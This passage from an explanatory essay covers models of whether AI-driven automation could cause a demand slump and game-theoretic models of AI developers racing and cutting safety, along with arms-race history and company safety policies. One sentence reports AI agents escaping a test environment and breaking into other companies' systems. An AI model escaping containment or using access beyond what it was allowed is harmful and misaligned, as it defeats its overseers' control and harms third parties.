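If output is initially 100, both sides equal 40. Suppose the central bank keeps the real interest rate unchanged. Owners' consumption then depends only on their wealth, which depends on capital income, J × Y. Investment either stays fixed or also depends on capital income. Nothing on the right-hand side changes unless capital income changes first, so capital income stays at 40. Output must therefore equal 40 ÷ J. When J rises from 0.40 to 0.43, output falls by 7 per cent, from 100 to 93, even though the economy could now produce more.

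With the paper's figures, employment falls by about 13 per cent. It falls further than output because machines do some of the work that people did before.

The other policy is to set the interest rate at whatever level keeps everybody employed. Firms then build the additional machines, and output eventually rises by 10 per cent. Fornaro and Wolf chose the productivity of capital so that the gain would be 10 per cent, as a compromise between forecasts that AI will add about 1 per cent to output in a decade and far more optimistic ones.

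| | Before | After, with the real interest rate fixed | After, with full employment (long run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |

In the middle column, the economy slumps seriously but settles at a lower level instead of spiraling down. Workers used to receive and spend 60 cents of each dollar of income, and now they receive and spend 57. That fraction is the loop gain, and its fall lowers the multiplier from 2.5 to about 2.3. CitriniResearch's loop has an additional step, in which lost sales push firms to automate further. The model leaves out this step because its firms already automate everything they can, so a critic of the scenario can't use the model to show that the step would be weak.

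In Fornaro and Wolf's model, much as in the layoffs model, each firm gains by automating but takes sales from all the others. Fornaro and Wolf call the result a paradox of productivity because even firms that automate can end up selling less. Their model is a more convincing account of the whole economy than the layoffs model because it includes every industry and lets owners spend and invest.

The fall of 7 per cent still depends on the central bank doing nothing when employment drops by an eighth. Fornaro and Wolf present this scenario as a benchmark and say they are not predicting a slump, or even calling one likely. They also leave out the possibility that AI speeds up scientific discovery, which could raise investment and owners' spending.

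### Why the central bank may struggle

A central bank that tries to produce the boom faces two difficulties, and the first is inflation. Better technology usually lowers prices. But when machines take over tasks, firms want fewer workers at the current wage, so the real wage must fall to keep everybody employed. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, and if pay stays the same, a 2 per cent fall in the real wage requires prices to rise by about 2 per cent.

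Whether prices rise overall depends on how much AI adds to productivity. In the model, inflation jumps at first because AI displaces workers immediately while the new machines take years to build. Inflation later settles slightly below the target. If the central bank insists on stable prices throughout, it has to keep interest rates high in the early years and accept unemployment. This trade-off is worst for technologies that replace workers without raising output much.

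The zero lower bound can become a problem later. At first the natural rate of interest rises because firms are borrowing to build machines. Once that boom ends, workers' smaller share of income holds back consumption, and the natural rate drops below its starting level. In the basic version of the model, it remains well above zero. To show how this problem could arise, Fornaro and Wolf consider an economy in which safe bonds initially pay only about half a per cent in real terms. After some years the central bank cannot cut its interest rate any further, and output falls well short of what the economy could produce.

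The danger therefore depends heavily on how high interest rates are when the investment boom ends. The American central bank's rate was between 3.75 and 4 per cent in late 2026, which leaves it much more room to cut than in the model's example.

### Subsidies, cheques and shares

Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies, or equivalently lower taxes on labour. The government would pay part of each firm's wage bill and tax owners to cover the cost. This would help with both difficulties, because labour would become cheaper for firms, which would hold down prices, and workers would receive more of the national income and spend it.

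A 5 per cent subsidy would be enough to raise workers' share from 57 back to 60 per cent in the example (0.57 ÷ 0.95 = 0.60). If investment is fixed, output also recovers to slightly above 100 without a change in the real interest rate. When everybody already has a job, however, the subsidy makes workers consume more, so the central bank has to raise interest rates and firms build fewer machines.

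A government can also send people money. This usually risks inflation, but less so when the economy can produce far more than people are buying, because output can rise to meet the extra spending. CitriniResearch assumes machines will produce more than ever, so these payments should carry unusually little risk of inflation.

CitriniResearch expects politics to hinder the government's response. In its scenario, federal revenue runs 12 per cent below forecast because it depends largely on taxes on pay. This happens just as more people need help, and the parties can't agree on a new tax. A deadlock is possible, but the lost revenue is a weaker obstacle than it looks, because the income that used to go to workers now goes to owners, and the government can tax them or borrow from them. Taxing them may not be simple, since profits are easier than wages to move abroad. The early inflation in Fornaro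 and Wolf's model may be a more serious obstacle, because rising prices will make the government hesitate to spend and the central bank hesitate to cut rates.

### An island where the owners have had enough

A small shift of income produced the 7 per cent slump. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, by Imas, describes a much larger shift. It begins with 100 workers and 10 owners on an island. They live on fish and coconuts, and each owner wants only ten of each a day. When machines take over the fishing, the workers all move to the coconut groves, where they earn wages and enjoy cheaper fish. When machines take over the groves too, nobody needs the workers. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200 and the workers can't pay for any.

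Imas turns this into numbers. Before advanced AI arrives, the labour share is 0.60. Workers spend 90 per cent of any extra income and owners 20 per cent, so the average MPC for the whole economy is:

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62

Households also do 38 of spending that does not depend on their current income. Output is therefore 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100.

AI then cuts the labour share to 0.05 and prices by 30 per cent. Cheaper goods raise the fixed part of spending from 38 only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. The average MPC is now:

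0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235

Output is 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52, so the economy has shrunk by nearly half even though its machines have become far more productive.

The result depends on the assumption that savings never become investment. If output stayed at 100, households would consume 40 + 23.5 = 63.5 and save the remaining 36.5. If firms invested that 36.5, output would stay at 100. Imas sets investment at zero, so output has to fall until households as a group no longer want to save anything. Even partial investment would raise output considerably, from 52 to 65 if firms invested 10 and to 78 if they invested 20.

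A second version of the model includes investment, starting at 15 per cent of output. To prevent a fall after the same shock, investment would have to exceed half of all output. Imas considers that unrealistic because firms won't build machines to make goods nobody will buy, and interest rates may not be able to fall far enough to persuade them. Without that increase, output drops to about 37, so including investment doesn't prevent the fall unless firms find something worth building.

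The other crucial assumption is that people run out of things to want. In the version without investment, output shrinks whenever the labour share falls below a threshold that depends on how much the fixed part of spending rises as goods get cheaper.

| Fixed part of spending after AI | Output shrinks if the labour share falls below |
|---|---|
| 38 (no increase) | 60% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
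| 60 | 29% |
| 70 | 14% |
| 80 | never |

Imas writes that the labour share would have to collapse for output to fall. But with the figure of 40 from Imas's own example, a drop from 60 to 56 per cent would be enough. Reassurance that output won't fall has to come from investment, or from people wanting more when goods become cheaper.

Imas thinks advanced AI will probably not shrink the economy, for several reasons. The change would be gradual, and people would keep jobs that require physical presence or personal trust. Wants have always grown to include things earlier generations never imagined, like air conditioning and video games, and rich owners may spend heavily on new products such as life-extending treatments. New products would also give firms a reason to invest. Governments would expand social insurance or shorten the working week long before output had halved.

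None of these is certain, but the economy would shrink only if all of them failed together. Imas therefore expects weak demand to slow growth rather than reverse it. As a precaution, Imas favours a public fund that owns shares in companies and pays every citizen a dividend, as Alaska does with its oil money. Citizens could not sell their stake, because those who did might be left with neither wages nor capital.

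### Too little saving instead of too much

*Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and colleagues, describes a different way for automation to shrink an economy. In their model, as Imas summarises it, each person works in one period of life and lives on savings in the next. Some people write software, and others provide personal services that machines can't.

Suppose software starts to last longer. At first, programmers are in demand because their work keeps its value, so wages and savings rise. But old software accumulates and reduces demand for new programmers. Once an unbeatable chess program exists, for example, nobody needs to hire someone to write another. Programmers move into personal services and push down wages there. Young people then earn less and save less, which leaves less money to fund the next generation's machines and buildings.

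In one simulation, in which young people save 20 per cent of their wages, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent and then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting level. Wages fall by 25 per cent and the stock of physical capital by 65 per cent. If people save 85 per cent instead, they end up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have decades to notice the problem and invest on the public's behalf.

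Too much saving causes the slump in Imas's first model and in Fornaro and Wolf's, whereas too little saving causes this decline. Giving money to people who will spend it helps in the first case, and giving it to people who will invest it helps in the second. Interest rates are a warning sign of weak demand when they fall towards zero, while a high return on capital is a sign that capital is scarce. Anyone who fears both outcomes at once should explain how an economy could save too much and too little at the same time.

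### The American economy in December 2026

A slump caused by weak demand should show up in several figures at once, and most American ones point the other way.

| | Latest figure | In a slump caused by weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Growing at an annual rate of 4.3% | Falling |
| Consumer spending | Growing at an annual rate of 3.8% | Falling |
| Unemployment | 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier | Rising |
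| Inflation | 3.7% | Falling |
| Central bank's interest rate | 3.75–4%, after a rise in September | Cut towards zero |
| Hourly wages | Up 3.0%, less than prices | Weak |

The growth figure covers July to September 2026 and comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In the first estimate, which put growth lower, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 per cent and investment in computers and similar equipment at 37.4 per cent, while housing investment fell by 3.3 per cent (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

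AI investment adds less to American output than these figures suggest because American firms import much of the equipment, as the economist James Hamilton points out in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). He also notes that the biggest change from the previous quarter was a rise in stocks of unsold goods. One quarter's rise proves little, but the figure is worth watching if demand weakens.

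The labour market data are harder to interpret. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment fell anyway because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. If that million had stayed and failed to find work, unemployment would be roughly 4.5 per cent, the same as a year earlier. But economists quoted in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) attribute the smaller labour force to ageing and lower immigration, and some consider the labour market tight.

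Interest rates are the strongest evidence against a shortage of demand, because the Federal Reserve is trying to restrain spending and so evidently doesn't think there is too little of it. In the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) from September, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh explains that it raised its rate because inflation had been too high for more than five years. Rainey's *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve left the rate unchanged in October, but that two of the twelve voting members wanted another increase.

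Strong productivity growth, high inflation and falling real wages resemble the early phase of Fornaro and Wolf's model, but other causes could explain them just as well. Fighting with Iran has raised energy prices, and Flight (2026) already warned in February, in *Infl-AI-tion Risks*, that tariffs and lower immigration would push up inflation along with AI investment. Unemployment is also lower than one would expect if machines were displacing people faster than employers could find them other work.

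These figures show that AI layoffs had not caused a general shortage of demand by late 2026, but they don't rule out a later one. In CitriniResearch's scenario, 2026 is a boom year with rising productivity and weak real wages, and the recession comes in 2027. Fornaro and Wolf also expect strong investment to hide weak consumption at first. A better test will come when companies stop increasing their spending on data centres, because growth in demand will then have to come from other spending.

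Even an optimist should worry about layoffs reducing demand while inflation is still well above the 2 per cent target. The Federal Reserve would then have plenty of room to cut interest rates but a strong reason to wait.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

National figures can hide losses in particular groups, so economists have also compared workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, researchers at Stanford, reported in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially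 reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

The American and French results suggest that AI is already making it harder for some young people to start a career, but they are much weaker evidence about total demand. Suppose the affected group would normally hold 1 per cent of all jobs (an invented figure). A 19 per cent shortfall in that group's jobs would then be about 0.2 per cent of total employment, and the loss would be smaller if some of these people found work elsewhere.

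Like the comparison of indebted American counties after 2008, such studies also miss effects common to both groups, including jobs lost everywhere because displaced workers spend less. The size of the gap between the groups therefore doesn't show whether total demand has fallen.

### A growing economy with poorer workers

Workers' total income can fall even if output doesn't. That income is the labour share times output, so if the share falls from s₀ to s₁, output has to grow by a factor of s₀ ÷ s₁ to restore workers' total income to its original level.

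| | Fall in the labour share | Growth in output that workers need to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Fornaro and Wolf | 60% to 57% | 5% |
| CitriniResearch | 56% to 46% | 22% |
| Imas | 60% to 5% | 1,100% |

If output in Fornaro and Wolf's example rose by 3 per cent instead of 10, the economy would grow and everybody could be employed, but workers would earn less in total than before. With CitriniResearch's figures, workers' total earnings would take almost five years of 4.3 per cent growth to recover, and the economy would look healthy throughout. These calculations leave out any dividends or benefits that workers receive. They also don't show differences among workers, some of whom will lose their careers even if total earnings rise.

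Something like this may already have happened before AI. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Robert Allen, who named the Engels' pause of early industrial Britain, believes the United States and Britain have been in another one since the early 1970s. Analysts at the Bank of America Institute also found that recent productivity gains had gone mostly to profits. Neither observation implies that demand is about to collapse, so refuting CitriniResearch's crash scenario does not refute them.

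Imas concludes that GDP should not be used to judge the damage AI does to people's lives. Interest rates are also a poor remedy for that damage. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, even if the central bank did its job perfectly and kept everyone in work, workers would be better off only if AI raised output by more than 5 per cent.

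## Whether competition makes AI developers cut safety

AI developers compete to build the most capable system, and testing takes time. A developer that skips tests to stay ahead may cause a disaster that also harms those who were careful. Nobody gains the safety that others lose in such a disaster, whereas in the argument about layoffs, money that one firm loses can become income elsewhere. The harm to others is therefore clear, but people dispute how much competition reduces care and whether developers could stop racing if they wanted to.

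### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins the race. With probability equal to the winner's s, the AI works, the winner gets 1, and every other team gets 1 − e. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster and every team gets 0. The enmity e ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

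Suppose that teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Adding teams reduces safety because a team with many rivals rarely wins, so it rarely suffers from the risk it adds to its own project, while the gain from moving ahead stays the same.

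When all teams know one another's capabilities, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety to s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The runner-up does better by overtaking if s is above Δ ÷ e, so the leader sets s at Δ ÷ e. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

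With μ = 2, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information is dangerous here because teams can use it to judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that knows its lead is small cuts safety to protect that lead.

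Adding teams can lower the risk. When μ is 6, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner among five teams is hardly ever weak.

The model assumes that skipping precautions helps a team win the race, so it can't be evidence for that claim. Its teams also choose their level of precaution only once and never see a rival slow down. A fully hostile team in the model regards disaster as no worse than losing, whereas many people who run AI companies say a disaster could be far worse.

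### One race, two games

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10. If both are careful, they split it and nothing goes wrong. A developer that races alone wins the whole prize. But if either races, there is a probability d of a disaster, in which the prize is destroyed and each developer loses 40.

A racer facing a careful rival can expect 10 × (1 − d) − 40d, or 10 − 50d. This exceeds 5, which it would get by being careful, only if d is below 10 per cent.

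| Developer A's expected payoff | d = 5% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 5 | 5 |
| A races, B is careful | 7.5 | 0 |
| A is careful, B races | −2 | −8 |
| Both race | 2.75 | −4 |

In the 5 per cent column, A does better by racing, whatever B does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the 20 per cent column, A does best by copying B, so the game is a stag hunt. The developers and the prize are the same in both columns.

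Assurance can work only in the second game. If d is 20 per cent, A should be careful if it thinks B is at least 44 per cent likely to be careful too. If d is 12 per cent, that threshold rises to 81 per cent. But if B believes d is 5 per cent, B will race whatever A promises, and A, knowing this, will race as well, even if A thinks d is 20 per cent. A developer who wants the others to slow down may therefore achieve more with evidence about the danger than with a promise.

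Once the rival is racing, the loss of 40 no longer affects A's decision, because A faces the same disaster whether or not it competes for the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds a model on this point and concludes that even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe would not restrain the racers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

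That conclusion assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer instead adds its own independent chance d of disaster, being careful is best even against a racer once d exceeds about 11 per cent, because joining in makes disaster more likely. At 20 per cent, A can expect −8 if it stays careful and −11.2 if it races too. In that case, developers don't need reassurance that their rivals will be careful, only an accurate idea of the risk. How much danger a second AI project adds is therefore as important as how dangerous one project is.

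The loss also includes only harm to the developers. If a court could make a racing developer pay for harm to the public, raising its loss from 40 to 400, racing against a careful rival would be worthwhile only if d were below 1.2 per cent. Liability can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but only if the company and the court would both survive the disaster.

### Is the race a choice?

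In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who were then working with OpenAI, list five conditions that make cooperation on safety likely: developers trust one another, gain a lot if all cooperate, lose little if they cooperate alone, gain little by cheating, and lose a lot if everybody cheats. The last four are payoffs in the table above, and people can change them. For example, joint safety research raises the gain from cooperation, and outside inspection makes cheating less attractive. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also point out that customers, courts and regulators already punish unsafe products, so competition doesn't automatically reward carelessness.

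Katja Grace of AI Impacts goes further. In a 2023 article for *Time*, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everybody can get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because somebody else might. In an earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she lists valuable technologies that people have held back from, such as human cloning and the genetic modification of embryos. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar case about countries, arguing that racing isn't in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything people can.)

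Grace is right that believing in a race helps to create one, as the stag hunt shows. Her examples are less convincing, because no large part of the stock market depended on human cloning. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that about 40 per cent of the American market is tied to AI. With that much money at stake, slowing down is expensive for an individual developer, even one who recognizes that it is a choice.

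### Seeing a rival stop

Recent models let developers watch one another and respond. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms develop a technology, and each decides when to stop for good. Further development may trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The same two games appear here. When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if its rival stops and to continue if its rival continues.

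If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. Both may continue until the disaster happens if they learn of a stop too slowly, or if each strongly suspects that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. At moderate levels of trust, learning somewhat faster can do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

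A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), allows firms to pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Fudenberg and Koh find that, among the equilibria they study, only racing is possible when the danger is low, only pacing is possible when it is high, and both are possible in between. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader pauses while the follower catches up. Faster safety research favours pacing, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their newest systems can do until release, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before others react.

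These results can be reconciled with *Racing to the precipice*, where more information meant more danger, because the two models involve different kinds of information. Teams in *Racing to the precipice* learn how strong their rivals are and can respond only by cutting their own safety, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing and can show restraint when their rivals do. A regulator would therefore do better to reveal whether developers are keeping to an agreed pace than to publish a ranking of who is ahead.

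### What one careful developer can achieve

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model the race. Three laboratories start with a system that automates AI engineering and work towards one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If each uses half of its computing power to make its models more capable, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 6 per cent, because safety research would have more time.

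Gan explains the gap by asking how much danger an extra month must remove before a laboratory accepts the delay. Measured as a cut in cumulative hazard, the common rule requires only 0.25 per cent, to make up for receiving the profits later. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 per cent, which has three parts:

- 0.25 for the later profits, as under the common rule
- 0.5 because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds
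- 7.5 because a month's delay lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize

If one laboratory alone slows to the pace that a common rule would set for all three, its two rivals reduce the share of computing power they use for capabilities only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring.

Publishing every discovery immediately would be as effective as the rule, because no laboratory could get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish later and leave some discoveries out, and foreign rivals also read what they publish.

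Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the importance of the prize until the laboratories raced at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that developers are racing. The share of the gap due to competition also depends on the assumed danger. At 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent, but competition for the prize explains less than half of the gap on average, and the rest comes from laboratories ignoring the danger to others.

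Experiments offer some direct evidence of how people behave under such pressure. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race, lasting nine rounds on average, in which two players choose safe or unsafe development each round. The unsafe choice always gives a higher payoff in that round, but it raises the risk of a setback for whoever wins. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' unsafe choices depended much more on the state of the competition than on the size of the risk or their own appetite for risk. This supports the idea that fear of losing drives recklessness. However, only the winner can suffer the setback in the game from *Humans Are More Diverse*, so that game can't show how people would treat a risk to everyone.

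### Richardson's test for a spiral

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, wrote down equations for countries that react to each other's weapons. If x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, then:

rate of change of x = ky − ax + g

rate of change of y = lx − by + h

The reaction coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The restraint coefficients a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would make it arm anyway. The race settles down only if the restraint coefficients multiplied together exceed the reaction coefficients multiplied together:

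a × b > k × l

The ratio kl ÷ ab is the loop gain for one full exchange between the two countries. In the invented examples below, a and b are 1, and g and h are 10.

| k | l | Loop gain | Where the race ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Both countries at 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | Both countries at 100 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | One at 75, the other at 32.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | No limit |

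The second row shows that a stable race can still end at a high level of arms. The third shows that one excitable country doesn't cause a spiral if the other is calm enough.

In Gan's example, each rival responds to a cut of 50 percentage points with a cut of only 15, and doesn't respond at all to very small changes. That is a weak reaction by Richardson's standard. The laboratories race because the prize makes speed attractive to each of them, much as each firm in the layoffs model automates regardless of what its rivals do. Developers may therefore still be unsafe even if they are not caught in a spiral.

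### What earlier arms races did

Richardson applied his theory to the years before 1914. The combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose by about £6 million in 1910, then by £10 million, £24 million and £50 million. Each increase was roughly double the last, which looks like a loop gain well above 1. But with only four increases, many other curves would fit too.

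Countries also build weapons in response to enemy weapons that don't exist. In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had lowered its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but the correction came too late to stop it from building about a thousand Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that better information would have made such a large arsenal unnecessary. The Soviet Union then built its own large force.

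Treaties later slowed the arms race, though some left important gaps. A 1972 agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers but not warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles led to the destruction of nearly 2,700 of them, with inspectors on site. The world's nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in the 2020s, although much of this decline was due to the end of the Cold War. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

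Studies disagree about how often arms races end in war. The political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that Wallace had split the two world wars into many separate pairs of countries. Paul Diehl counted differently in 1983 and found that only a quarter of disputes after a mutual build-up led to war, and that ten of the 13 wars had followed no such build-up. A 2005 study by Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison again found that arms races between rivals made war more likely.

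The link between arms races and war is probably real but much weaker than Wallace's figures suggest, since countries that expect to fight have a reason to arm. Arms races are also an imperfect guide to AI, because arms do harm when somebody decides to use them, whereas the feared AI disaster is an accident that could happen while every developer wants peace. The more useful lesson from arms races is that limits worked when each government could count the other's missiles. Limits on AI would be harder to check this way, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not what its chips are computing.

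### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first safety policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that unconditional promise on 24 February 2026.

The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) also named other difficulties. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model was dangerous, the US federal government had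 little interest in regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the planned safeguards, such as security against the most capable governments.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic made commitments that depend on its competitors:

1. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.
2. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay until it does.
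3. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, it will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments suit a player in a stag hunt, who cooperates when the others do. They don't cover a close race against careless rivals, where *Racing to the precipice* predicts the greatest danger. Since April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has stated that the company may pause in other cases too, and the July version says that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but this is a statement of intent that doesn't bind the company.

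*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, says that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. The policy change is good evidence that competition weakens promises, because Anthropic itself gave competition as the reason. It is weaker evidence that competition has made any model less safe. Anthropic reports that it put its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in place at a reasonable cost. It also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, so safety practices evidently spread between rivals while they were inexpensive.

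Other developers had earlier adopted policies that depend on what their rivals do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, by contrast, lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that rival. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them.

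A clause that only lets a company relax its safety measures when competitors relax theirs increases the reaction coefficients in Richardson's equations. If the clause also requires the company to improve its measures when competitors improve theirs, it can spread stricter safety practices as well as weaker ones. Anthropic's policy has both features, but it requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or every relevant competitor is careful.

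### Developers who ask for a brake

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh quote this in *Racing to Ruin*, along with the reply of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who would also prefer that but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

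Hassabis's openness to a pause that bound everybody is consistent with a stag hunt, but players in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome such a pause. The two games differ in whether a developer would stay paused if it could secretly resume. Amodei's concern about enforcement suggests he expects some developers would resume.

The pressure to slow down grew over the summer. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its training in response, so a single developer can stop, at least briefly and after an incident like this. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense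 pressure not to slow down alone.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Fudenberg and Koh's results support that step more directly than the other two, because companies can respond to a rival's restraint only if they can see it.

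Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A leader gains from freezing everyone's position. But the frontier slows only when the leader pauses, and in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium the leader waits while the follower catches up. A leader who asked for limits only on the followers would deserve more suspicion.

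### Accords, laws and talks

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The signatories agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for common standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

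The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. In Gan's model such an accord doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speed as before. Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies spend more on safety. If every laboratory raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the laboratories would also race faster. So the accord may come to reduce corner-cutting modestly. It doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, and would help more if it did.

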